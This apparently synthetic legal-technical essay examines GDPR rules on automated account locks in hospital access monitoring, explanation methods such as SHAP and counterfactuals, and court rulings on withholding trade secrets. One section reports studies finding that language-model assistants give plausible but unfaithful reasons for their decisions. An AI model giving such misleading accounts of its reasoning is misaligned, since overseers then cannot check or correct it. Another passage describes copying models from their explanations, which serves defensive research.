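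**Blocking a patient from a portal** can be trivial or serious. Patients use portals to read test results, book appointments and order repeat prescriptions. Suppose a tool detects a login from another country followed by rapid downloads, and blocks the account until the patient confirms their identity. If this takes two minutes by text message, the effect is small, and the block protects the patient's records from theft.

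The opposing argument is stronger for the patient than for the nurse in one respect, because a patient who is abroad or ill may not be able to reach anyone, while the nurse can walk to the privacy office. A patient who misses a result or runs out of medicine while waiting five days for access has lost access to part of their healthcare, which the guidelines treat as a typical significant effect. A hospital that also takes bookings by phone would have a better defence than one that has moved everything online. Permanently excluding a patient whom the software classifies as abusive would be very hard to defend unless a person made the decision.

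### The lawful routes

An action that falls within Article 22(1) is lawful only if one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2) applies. The hospital must then give the person an explanation on request.

The contract exception is the most promising one for an automatic lock, but the hospital would have to show that the lock is necessary for the nurse's employment contract. This is plausible for a stolen password, where an intruder could do serious damage while the hospital waits for a person to decide. It is less plausible for snooping, since the nurse has already read the record by the time the tool flags it, and usually little would be lost if a privacy officer decided in the morning whether to restrict the account. Automatically suspending the nurse from work would be even harder to justify as necessary, because the hospital could lock the account at once and leave the employment decision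 to a manager.

Explicit consent is a poor basis for monitoring staff because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. A hospital could also hardly let staff opt out of the lock, since a dishonest nurse could then avoid it.

The remaining exception is for decisions that EU or national law authorises. Recital 71 lists purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions, including fraud monitoring and ensuring "the security and reliability of a service provided by the controller". This is not a general exemption for security tools, so the hospital still needs a law that authorises the decision.

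Hospitals could argue that Article 32 of the GDPR and the NIS2 directive authorise such decisions under Article 22(2)(b), because both oblige them to secure their systems and a duty to stop attacks implies permission to use the necessary means. They could add that Article 22(2)(b) requires only that a law "authorises" the decision, while the stricter phrase "expressly authorised" appears in the recital. But the authorising law must also lay down suitable safeguards for the person. In Schufa, the CJEU held that these include the rights listed in Article 22(3), such as human intervention, as well as measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination. A general duty to keep systems secure does not provide these safeguards for a nurse whose account has been locked.

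The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about Germany's credit-scoring statute because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation. A general security duty is less specific than that statute, so it looks like an even weaker legal basis for automated decisions. A member state could solve the problem by passing a law on automated security measures in hospitals that includes a right to quick human review.

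### When the decision uses health data

Article 22(4) further limits automated decisions by allowing them to use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. As with the UK's Article 22B, it is unclear whether this restriction covers the access-monitoring tool, which uses patients' data to make decisions about nurses.

The hospital's best answer is that Article 22(4) protects people only from decisions based on their own sensitive data, and the tool gets no information about the nurse's health. Recital 71 gives this some support, because it addresses discrimination against people on grounds such as their health status. But the ban in Article 22(4) is not expressly limited to decisions based on the person's own data. The Schufa judgment mentions Article 22(4) only briefly and does not settle the question.

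If the literal reading is correct, the contract exception is not enough for this tool. Consent would not be practical either, because the data is the patients' and the hospital would need explicit consent from every patient whose appointments the tool checks. The hospital would therefore need a law that meets the public interest condition.

A hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by separating the tool's two jobs. The tool can use the login time, device, location and number of records opened to detect stolen passwords, and lock accounts automatically on that basis. To detect snooping, it has to compare staff with patients, and it can send those alerts to a privacy officer who decides before anything happens to the nurse.

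## What an explanation must contain, and whether current methods supply it

If a hospital has to explain an automatic lock, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) requires it to describe, briefly and intelligibly, how the tool actually used the person's data. The Court did not choose a method. SHAP and LIME, the best-known feature-attribution methods, score how much each input contributed to the tool's output. A counterfactual explanation, which describes how different inputs would have changed the result, is closer to what the Court said could be sufficient.

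### Three ways to explain a score of 0.80

Suppose the access-monitoring tool looks at only two risk factors: a missing care relationship and a shared surname. It scores sessions as follows.

| Risk factors present | Score | Account at a threshold of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | Open |
| Shared surname only | 0.20 | Open |
| No care relationship only | 0.30 | Open |
| Both | 0.80 | Locked |

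SHAP divides the difference between the nurse's score and a baseline score among the inputs. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. The method adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the score. Two factors allow only two orders:

- If the missing care relationship comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, and the surname then raises it to 0.80. The factors contribute 0.20 and 0.50.
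- If the surname comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.20, and the missing care relationship then raises it to 0.80. The surname contributes 0.10 and the missing care relationship 0.60.

The missing care relationship therefore gets the average of 0.20 and 0.60, which is 0.40. The surname gets the average of 0.50 and 0.10, which is 0.30. Together they make up the whole rise of 0.70. A tool with 20 inputs would have more than two quintillion orders, so the software samples them or uses shortcuts that work for certain types of model.

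These values also depend on the baseline, which here is a session with neither factor. A vendor might instead compare the nurse's session with other sessions that had no care relationship. The baseline would then be 0.30, the surname would account for the remaining 0.50, and the missing care relationship would account for nothing. Both calculations are correct, but the nurse would receive different reasons for the same lock depending on which one the vendor used.

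LIME builds a simple stand-in for the model. It makes altered copies of the session, has the model score them, and fits a linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. This formula is the stand-in, and its coefficients are the explanation. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that the explanation may not be faithful to the model, because it describes the stand-in.

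In the nurse's case, LIME would give the same 0.40 and 0.30 as SHAP if all four combinations in the table counted equally. LIME's stand-in model would then score the nurse's session at 0.70, although the real model scored it 0.80. If each altered factor halved a copy's weight, the coefficients would be about 0.47 and 0.37. Someone has to choose the weighting, and the nurse would probably not be told about it.

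Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made the legal case for counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to explanation. The paper defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that certain values produced a score, and that other values would have produced a different score if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally it changes as little as possible. Two counterfactuals apply to the nurse. The session would have scored 0.20 if the schedule had shown a care relationship, and 0.30 if the nurse had a different surname, and either change would have kept the account open.

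Their legal argument starts from people's reasons for wanting an explanation, which may be to understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a favourable decision next time. None of these requires understanding a model's internal workings. An "if" sentence also suits the GDPR's requirement for plain language, and it reveals little about the algorithm or other people's data. The three wanted controllers to go beyond what they thought the GDPR required, by giving counterfactuals for favourable as well as unfavourable decisions, even when a human had taken part.

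### What the nurse learns from each answer

The SHAP values show the nurse that the missing care relationship mattered more than the shared surname, but they leave out the threshold and are misleading about how the factors combine. On its own, the missing care relationship adds 0.20 to the baseline of 0.10, and the surname adds 0.10. The model adds another 0.40 only when both are present, and SHAP splits that evenly between them. A nurse who added the surname's SHAP value of 0.30 to the baseline would therefore conclude that a shared surname alone scores 0.40, when the model gives it 0.20.

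The counterfactuals are clearer on this point because they show that the tool needed both factors to lock the account. They also help the nurse see what to do. Changing surname isn't a realistic option, but the nurse can ask the ward manager to correct the schedule. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend considering what a person can change when choosing which counterfactuals to give, and they think several are often more informative than one.

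Neither method can detect an error in the schedule. If the nurse was treating the patient on an unscheduled shift, the explanation only shows where to look for the mistake. The methods also don't show whether a shared surname is good evidence of snooping. The hospital would need data on the outcomes of past alerts to judge that.

An explanation's value to the nurse also depends on how the hospital handles challenges. If a privacy officer ignores the software and decides the case from scratch, the reasons for the original score will have little effect on the new decision, as *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* acknowledges. The reasons matter more if the officer corrects the data and runs the tool again, because the nurse then needs to know which data to challenge.

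### A notice in plain words

The hospital could send the nurse something like this:

> Our access-monitoring software locked your account at 14:10 on 3 June, after you opened a patient's record. Nobody reviewed the decision before it took effect. The software compared your surname and work schedule with the patient's surname and ward. You and the patient have the same surname, and the schedule did not show you caring for the patient. The software treats each of these as a weak sign that someone may be looking up a relative, and both together as a strong sign. Your account would have stayed open if the schedule had shown you caring for the patient or if your surnames had been different. If you were treating the patient, or if any of this is wrong, you can call the privacy office. A privacy officer can restore your access and will review the decision.

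This would probably meet the Court's standard for the two-factor tool. It names the data, describes how the software used them and explains the result, without a formula or numbers. The nurse could separately ask for the score as personal data. "Unusual access pattern detected" would be too vague. A bar labelled "care_rel_missing +0.40" would be accurate, but few nurses could interpret it.

Real tools use more inputs. If this one also considered the hour, the device and the nurse's home address, the notice should name them too, because the nurse is entitled to know which personal data the tool used. If they made little difference, the notice could say so. The hospital should check each "if" statement in the notice by running the altered session through the version of the tool that locked the account.

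### How legal experts judged the methods

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked GDPR specialists to judge explanations of a refused loan. The specialists took the role of a bank's legal consultant, and the explanations were meant for ordinary customers. The researchers designed the study before the Court's ruling. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine usable questionnaires and conducted six interviews of roughly half an hour each.

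The bank in the scenario was fictional, but the researchers trained a real random forest model on German credit data, and it classified about 82% of cases correctly. Every expert saw a SHAP chart of the model's general behaviour and two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a SHAP chart for that customer, a table of counterfactuals from the DiCE method, and a pair of rules from the LORE method, one giving the grounds for the refusal and the other showing what would have reversed it. The study did not include LIME.

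The experts mostly found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. The general SHAP chart did worst because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. The experts were evenly divided on whether the individual SHAP chart would let a customer contest the refusal. A small majority thought the DiCE counterfactuals would, although most also thought an average consumer would find them unclear. The experts did not think either method allowed customers to check that the decision was lawful and fair. One wrote that the counterfactuals would make a customer happy but did not help to assess the risk of discrimination.

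Several experts wanted plain text alongside the charts or in place of them, and the notice to the nurse uses plain text. One suggested giving a short answer first with more detail on request, which a link to the full list of inputs would provide.

The ranking of the methods is tentative because nine people can't represent the legal profession and only four answers concerned LORE. The general complaint is more persuasive, because some of these people struggled even though they were specialists in the subject, and an ordinary employee is unlikely to do better with the same chart. State and colleagues also assumed that the bank would explain its model truthfully. A nurse in a dispute with an employer may not want to assume that about the employer.

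### Whether attribution methods agree and are faithful

El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, tested SHAP, LIME and two other attribution methods on four public datasets of network traffic. Each set-up combined a model with an explanation method, and for each dataset they measured how similarly 66 pairs of set-ups ranked the inputs. The average correlations for the four datasets were between 0.26 and 0.31, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

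Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because different models can reach the same result for different reasons. But that doesn't explain why SHAP and LIME disagree about the same model. On one dataset, their rankings of a neural network's inputs had a correlation of −0.14, so an input that one method ranked highly was slightly more likely to rank low with the other. This is only one comparison, but a hospital in that position could not tell from the two charts which reason to give the nurse.

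El-Mahmoud and colleagues identify one cause of disagreement between explanation methods. The methods test a model on altered inputs, including some that could not occur, such as a non-TCP connection with TCP markers. A hospital equivalent might be a zero-second session in which a nurse read forty pages. They prove that if two models behave identically on every valid input, a method that tests only valid inputs will explain both in the same way. Adding impossible inputs may produce different explanations for the two models. Versions designed to follow the rules of network traffic agreed with one another more than the standard versions did, but the average correlation rose only from 0.22 to 0.37.

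They also measured faithfulness, or how well an explanation matches what the model does. They replaced the inputs a method ranked highest with average values and checked whether the model's output changed accordingly. For the neural network, SHAP averaged 0.63 across the four datasets and LIME averaged 0.28. In the versions that respected the traffic rules, SHAP stayed at 0.62 but LIME fell to −0.07. These figures favour SHAP, but the test is imperfect because replacing a value with an average can itself create an impossible connection.

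The ranking of methods isn't consistent across studies. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) scored four methods on 2,000 data points with a different kind of neural network, and a method called DeepLIFT beat SHAP on faithfulness. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found that SHAP did better than DeepLIFT. A hospital therefore can't assume that the method with the best published score is the best for its own tool.

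A method can also be repeatable without being right. In *Extending XReason* (2025), SHAP gave identical results when the researchers ran it twice on the same intrusion data. But its rankings had an average correlation of only 0.14 with those from a formal method, which finds the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the model's result. LIME's average was 0.18. The researchers treat the formal method's results as correct, which makes the comparison slightly unfair because SHAP is designed to measure how much each input contributed. In the nurse's case, the formal method would list both factors, because the lock required both, but it would not show which contributed more.

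*Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) similarly found that SHAP's explanations varied more than those of a logic-based method across examples of the same attack, and that SHAP sometimes missed inputs that are important to how the attack works. The second finding is ambiguous, because a faithful explanation should leave out an important input if the model ignores it.

*UNAD+* (2026) is more favourable to LIME. It reports that explanations for representative cases were broadly consistent, even after small changes to the input, but the researchers selected those cases themselves and judged consistency by inspection. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) warns that small changes can alter an explanation while barely affecting the prediction. Two nurses with almost identical sessions might then receive different reasons for being locked out.

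All these experiments used network traffic, where the inputs are many and often overlap. An access-monitoring tool with a few clear inputs should be easier to explain, and SHAP's arithmetic for the two-factor tool is exact. But none of these experiments included such a tool, so the hospital would have to test its own.

### Whether explanations help analysts decide

An explanation that is useful to a privacy officer might be useless to the nurse. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) had experts judge whether a classifier's alerts were correct, with and without SHAP values, and found no significant difference in performance. The SHAP values influenced how the experts reasoned, but the model's confidence score was still one of their main sources of evidence.

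The limited evidence from real security teams is similar. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes an earlier deployment in which analysts made little use of an explanation tool and it did not improve their accuracy. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) suggests some reasons: explanation tools integrate poorly with analysts' other software, slow down live investigations, and present their results in terms that don't correspond to security concepts. Similarly, a privacy officer would learn more from an explanation such as "not on the ward's schedule" than from the name of a database column.

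The most encouraging experiment is by Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation. The results were:

| Style of explanation | Correct judgements | Average time per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
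| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

The difference between the two best styles was not statistically significant. Both did significantly better than the confidence bar alone, which is most like showing a privacy officer only a score of 0.80. Participants read the written reasons quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them without enough thought. Counterfactuals took more effort, but participants spent longer examining them, and some used them to check whether the software's logic matched their own.

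The study had no group that worked without any explanation or AI recommendation, so it can compare explanation styles but can't show how much the software helped overall. Each style's result comes from 96 judgements, half of them by students. Rajhans works for the security company Palo Alto Networks and describes the study's design advice as preliminary. Given this evidence, a hospital could reasonably try counterfactuals in its alerts, but it should measure whether they improve its own officers' decisions.

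Many papers make stronger claims on less evidence. *PROVEX* (2025) relies on peers' feedback and the researchers' own case study to conclude that its explanations are helpful. For *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026), Ayan, Rashid and colleagues surveyed experts about the trustworthiness, reliability and usability of an intrusion detector with SHAP charts. Such a survey doesn't show whether experts can judge the alerts correctly. The paper's two models reached 99% accuracy overall but caught only 33% and 23% of one rare type of attack, in which an ordinary user gains full control of a machine. An analyst reading clear explanations of the alerts could easily have trusted either model too much.

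### When a language model gives its own reasons

Some security teams now use language models that read an alert, collect evidence and explain their conclusions. Such a model could write a notice to the nurse in seconds, and the notice would probably be clearer than a SHAP chart. But the reasons it gives may not be the ones that determined the result. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no special access to how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision.

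*Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests this by finding which concepts in a question most affect a model's answer and comparing them with the concepts its explanation mentions. The researchers tried three language models on two sets of questions and found explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. A hospital could run a similar test if an assistant locked the nurse's account and gave the missing care relationship as the reason. It could add the care relationship to the data and run the same session twenty times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the assistant still locked the account eighteen times, its stated reason would be inadequate.

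Experiments on security tasks are scarcer. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) compared the words that influenced models' verdicts on emails with the words that influenced their explanations. On phishing emails, one model, Wizard 7B, was 80% accurate but had a consistency score of only 0.12. Models with more consistent explanations often did poorly at identifying phishing. The test used 40 emails, and results from a 7-billion-parameter model of that period are weak evidence about the assistants hospitals can buy in late 2026.

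By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers some evidence that a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. About 7% of explanations from frontier models were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong, compared with about 15% for two very small models. The tasks did not involve security, but if the 7% rate carried over to a privacy office with 40 alerts a day, about three explanations a day would be seriously misleading, and staff might not be able to tell which ones from the wording.

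This matters to the nurse because the law requires an account of the procedure the hospital actually applied. An assistant's stated reasons are a draft of that account and need checking. The greater danger for the privacy office may be that the assistant wrongly dismisses an alert. In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), 25 security practitioners said their concern was shifting from false alarms to attacks they would miss by relying too heavily on language models.

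One answer is to limit what the language model decides. In *MARS* (2026), a system for analysing malware, the language model makes claims about a file and assigns each a category and severity. A fixed rule outside the model then calculates the score. Anyone with the saved claims can repeat the calculation exactly. However, the model might make different claims next time, and its reasons for them remain hidden. A hospital that built its tool this way could confidently explain the scoring rule to the nurse, but it would still have to check claims such as "no care relationship" against the schedule.

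Another approach is to have the assistant gather evidence for a person. The assistant in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) collects information from several systems and drafts a report, while the analyst makes the final decision. The researchers told analysts to treat its output as support and not as an authority.

### Readable models or explanations added afterwards

Some researchers would avoid these problems by using only models simple enough for people to read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for this in 2019. She argued that an explanation added afterwards must be wrong in some cases, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself. For important decisions, she preferred a model that needs no separate explanation.

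Access monitoring is a promising place to try this. In *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), Fabbri and LeFevre assumed that staff usually open a record for a reason that can be found in other hospital data. Their system looks for database records that connect the patient to the employee, such as an appointment with a doctor in the employee's department, and turns common connections into readable templates. On data from the University of Michigan Health System, it could explain over 94% of accesses.

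That figure is impressive, but an access can fit a template and still be improper, as when a curious colleague in the right department opens a record. There are also too many unexplained accesses to investigate individually. At a hospital with 50,000 sessions a day, 6% would be 3,000, far more than the 40 alerts its privacy office can handle. The hospital would still need to rank them, and it might want a more complex model for that.

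A simple model can also fail to reproduce the two-factor tool's behaviour. A plain points system that added 0.20 for a missing care relationship and 0.10 for a shared surname would give the nurse 0.40 and never lock the account. To match the tool, the readable model has to combine the two factors, as in "lock the account if there is no care relationship and the surnames match". That rule is easy to read, but a decision tree with 500 such branches would not be. State and colleagues note that even formally interpretable models can be too complex for the people they affect.

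Defenders of explanations added afterwards can also point out that Rudin's objection is stronger against LIME than against counterfactuals. LIME approximates the model, whereas the hospital can test a counterfactual by running the actual tool with the schedule corrected and seeing the score fall to 0.20. If the tool always gives the same output for the same input, the counterfactual is exactly true of that session. It is incomplete because it covers only the changes somebody thought to test, but the Court has not asked for a complete account of the model.

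The hospital's need to check its own rules is therefore a stronger reason to use a readable model than the nurse's notice is. A privacy officer who can read the rules may notice a bad one before it locks anybody out, while a counterfactual is usually available only once there is a session to explain. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* raises a concern about conflicts of interest that applies when an employer chooses both the explanation and the method that produces it. With a readable rule, the hospital would have less room to pick the most convenient reason. But if a complex model catches many more stolen passwords, giving it up would leave patients' records less secure. The hospital can check by testing both kinds of model on the same past sessions.

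A readable model may still contain a rule that nobody should use. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) has the subtitle "Why Justifiable AI Matters", and participants in two of the interviews by State and colleagues wanted a justification as well as an explanation. The hospital can truthfully tell the nurse that a shared surname helped to lock the account. But to justify using surnames, it would need evidence that they help to identify snooping without repeatedly locking out staff from communities where a few surnames are common.

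## How much may be withheld to protect security and trade secrets

Explaining to nurses why their accounts were locked also gives dishonest ones information about how the hospital detects snooping. Hospitals and vendors therefore want to withhold part of the explanation. EU law sometimes allows this, but if they cite trade secrets or other people's data as the reason, a regulator or court makes the final decision.

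### What an explanation can give away

In their research review *Next-Generation Lightweight Explainable AI for Cybersecurity*, Alshudukhi, Ali and colleagues (2025) warn that attackers can use explanations to get malware past a detector or to learn about a model's training data. They say explanations can also help defenders by revealing weaknesses that engineers can then fix.

How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on how detailed it is. In one study cited in the review, a SHAP analysis showed that a malware classifier relied most on the size of a program's code and the number of sections in its file. Human experts already looked for these features, so a capable attacker could probably have guessed them. Exact cut-offs would have been more useful.

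Vendors also worry that someone could copy their model. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues showed that a model can be copied from explanations based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input. This took orders of magnitude fewer queries than copying the model from its predictions. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020), Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs made close copies from counterfactuals, which weakens the claim by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell that counterfactuals reveal little about an algorithm.

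However, these experiments involve querying a model many times. The nurse gets one explanation of a past session. A hospital that explains a few dozen locks a year is unlikely to reveal the vendor's model. The risk would be much greater if the hospital let staff enter made-up sessions and see the scores.

Explanations can also expose other people's data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick found in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021) that some explanations leak significant information about whether a particular record was in the training data. Even an explanation in plain language can disclose personal details. If the tool reacted because the nurse and the patient live on the same street, saying so tells the nurse where the patient lives.

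One defence that Alshudukhi and colleagues discuss is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a result barely depends on any one person's record. In a notice to the nurse, an explanation altered this way might no longer describe what the tool did, so for a single notice it is safer to leave a detail out than to alter it.

### How the 2025 judgment deals with secrets

Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, the right of access should not adversely affect the rights or freedoms of others, including trade secrets and the copyright in software, but this should not result in "a refusal to provide all information". Article 15(4) makes the protection of others' rights and freedoms binding, but mentions only the right to a copy of one's data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal relied on that limit when it rejected Uber's plea for secrecy in 2023.

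In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Vienna court asked whether Article 15(4) also limits explanations of automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU based its answer on the broader principle that data protection is not an absolute right and that courts must balance it against other rights. It borrowed a procedure from *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, a 2023 judgment about evidence in lawsuits. Under that judgment, a national court can require a party to show the court personal data, weigh the interests with full knowledge of the facts, and then release all or part of the data to the other side.

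If a controller believes that an explanation it owes someone contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must now give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then balances the interests and decides how much the person receives.

EU law requires a balance in each case, so a member state can't fix the result in advance. This ruled out an Austrian provision under which people generally had no right of access if it would compromise a business or trade secret. By the same logic, a national law that always forced companies to disclose their trade secrets would probably fail too.

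Read literally, the judgment would require a hospital to send material to the regulator whenever it withheld a trade secret, even if nobody had complained. Regulators would then receive many undisputed files, so the duty will probably matter mainly after a complaint or lawsuit. The Vienna court had asked what rights CK would have if the judges saw material that she could not. The Court of Justice did not specify those rights, so it is unclear how someone in her position could respond to evidence they could not see.

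The regulator's right to information is clearer. It can demand any information it needs from a controller or a processor, and its staff have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave. A vendor that handles staff data for the hospital therefore can't refuse a regulator just because the model is confidential under its contract with the hospital.

Many requests should not raise the question of what may be withheld, because an explanation does not have to include the algorithm. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) suggests that controllers prepare a simple account of the process and the data involved, to try to avoid having to disclose technical details.

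### Security reasons that are not trade secrets

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has a holder who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The vendor's weights could meet all three conditions. The hospital's threshold of 0.60 probably fails the second, because the hospital wants to keep it from snoopers but makes no money from its secrecy.

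The Court of Justice did not say directly whether such a security interest counts. Its reasoning covers information whose disclosure could infringe the rights and freedoms of others, "in particular" personal data and trade secrets, which suggests that other kinds of information could qualify. A hospital could argue that the "others" are its patients, whose records a secret detection rule protects. This is a good argument, but the formal ruling mentions only personal data and trade secrets. A regulator or court would probably examine a security claim at least as closely as a trade secret claim.

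Article 23 of the GDPR also allows EU or national law to restrict people's rights, but a hospital can't create such a restriction in its own security policy. The permitted purposes include public security, preventing and detecting crime, dealing with breaches of ethics in regulated professions, and protecting the rights of others. Cybersecurity is not listed by name, but snooping on patients can be both a crime and a breach of a nurse's professional duties. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate and respect the essence of the right. The law must also specify, where relevant, its scope, the controllers it covers and the safeguards against abuse.

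The Netherlands has such a law. Article 41 of its act implementing the GDPR largely copies the list in Article 23 of the GDPR, including the prevention of crime. In September 2024 the Hague District Court applied that ground in a case involving the bank bunq, according to A&O Shearman's *The Dutch Hague Court upholds Bunq's decision in GDPR data access case*. Bunq's monitoring system had flagged a payment, and the bank blocked the customer's account while it checked the source of his income. It unblocked the account on the day he sent the documents. He wanted to know why bunq had investigated him and how the system worked.

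The court found that employees had decided what to do after the alert, so the customer had no right to information about the system's logic. Bunq could also withhold further details of its investigation, because its duty to fight money laundering outweighed his interest in knowing them. The court noted that he had some explanation, since he knew a payment had prompted the inquiry and could see all his payments.

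A&O Shearman thinks Article 15(4) could justify the same result. A hospital could cite the bunq case if a privacy officer had reviewed an alert before acting on it. The case would help less with an automatic lock, because bunq's decision was not solely automated. Banks also have specific legal duties to look for suspicious payments, while a hospital's security duties are more general. It is debatable whether a statute that copies Article 23 almost word for word specifies its scope and safeguards well enough, but unlike the Austrian provision, it leaves room to weigh each case.

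Germany's 2017 Federal Data Protection Act has a narrower rule that applies more directly to security logs. Under Section 34, the right of access does not cover data that serve only to safeguard data or monitor data protection, if answering the request would take disproportionate effort and the controller has measures in place to prevent any other use of the data. A hospital that also uses its access logs to discipline nurses could hardly meet the last condition.

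### The user X hid from search results

On 11 October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, posted a link on X to a news article about criticism of EU plans to combat child abuse material. The post included the Dutch word for child pornography. X's detection system flagged it and hid Mekić's account and posts from searches, a form of shadow banning, which makes a user's posts harder to find. Five days later, X reviewed the restriction, found it was a mistake and lifted it. X did not notify Mekić when it imposed the restriction or when it lifted it. Universiteit Leiden (2025) reports that he learned of the shadow ban from other users.

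Mekić asked for his data and the logic behind any automated decisions. X first referred him to its privacy policy, then identified the post three months after his request. It refused to disclose more, saying this would reveal trade secrets, which it feared he would publish.

The Amsterdam District Court ruled against X on 4 July 2024 (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). It accepted that X itself can be one of the "others" whose rights limit access, and said Mekić had no right to the algorithm, which he had not requested. But the court found that X had barely supported its trade secrets claim and had not linked it to particular data. The court agreed that X was responsible for protecting its platform and did not fault it for restricting the account while it investigated, but objected to how little X had told Mekić.

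X had also argued that the decision was not automated because people had set the system's parameters. The court disagreed, since no one had taken part in the decision to restrict this account. It found the effect significant because Mekić used the account for his work, and because he might have had trouble entering the United States if X had reported him to an American child protection organisation. The second reason is weaker because X denied making a report and the court found too little evidence that it had.

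The court ordered X to explain the factors and reasons behind the restriction, or pay €4,000 a day. X also had to give Mekić information about reputation scores, labels and Guano, its internal log of actions taken on an account. The court held that X should have told him about the restriction when imposing it. That goes further than the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling, which dealt only with explanations a person requests. A day later, in a separate case, the Amsterdam court held that X's silence had also breached the EU's Digital Services Act (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*).

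In August 2024 X offered Mekić some information if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, but he refused. X then asked the court to lift or reduce the penalties. In March 2025 the court rejected the request because X could have complied and had chosen to give only limited information, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*.

X also released its Guano notes with large parts blacked out, and appealed against the original order. Irion, Leerssen and Metikos, in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, an expert opinion for the appeal, considered it unlikely that the log was a trade secret. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026. Its judges read the full notes and assessed the redactions section by section, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). The results were:

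| What X had blacked out | Could X withhold it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Content moderation labels | No | X could not show why telling this user would help people get round its systems |
| Advertising labels | No | They showed a level of reliability and did not reveal how the system worked |
| Spam filter labels | No | There were few of them, some were outdated, and X showed no concrete risk |
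| Account security data | No | They added little to what the user already knew |
| Technical data | No | X raised only general objections |
| Exact times of automated actions | Yes, but it had to give the day | The system's response speed could help people misuse bots |
| Employees' names | Yes | They were other people's data, and the user did not want them |

The court allowed X to withhold the exact times because X explained how someone might misuse that particular detail. It did not require X to prove in advance that disclosure would help an attacker, which defenders could argue is impossible.

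In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet*, the Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that the judgment against X applied Article 15 without reinterpreting it. She also concluded from the judgment that controllers can successfully refuse access only in exceptional circumstances. The judgment was enforceable immediately, so a further appeal would not by itself have let X delay compliance.

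Controllers sometimes win disputes over withholding information. The Arnhem-Leeuwarden Court of Appeal held that a company may restrict information about who has received someone's data if disclosing it would reveal trade secrets, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2025). A customer list has obvious commercial value, so withholding it is easier to justify than withholding an old spam label.

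### What the hospital could tell the nurse

The hospital can safely give the nurse most of the explanation. The nurse already knows when the account locked and can see the shift roster. The score of 0.80 is the nurse's personal data, and X had to disclose similar scores and labels.

The hospital should also give the two reasons for the lock, which are the shared surname and the missing care relationship. Disclosing the surname check might make a snooper feel safer looking up a cousin with a different surname. But most employees could guess that hospitals check for shared surnames, and an honest nurse can't contest the lock properly without knowing the reasons.

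The threshold of 0.60 helps only someone who can work out what a session will score, so "security reasons" alone would be a weak answer if the nurse asks for it. The hospital can still leave it out of the notice if the notice explains what would have kept the account open, because the nurse then doesn't need it. The hospital has a much stronger case for withholding the threshold and the weights together, since staff could use them to calculate in advance which sessions would avoid a lock.

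Secrecy is also easier to justify for limits that people can deliberately stay below. If the tool flags anyone who opens more than a certain number of records an hour, the hospital could tell the nurse that they had opened an unusually high number for that ward and give the exact limit only to the regulator.

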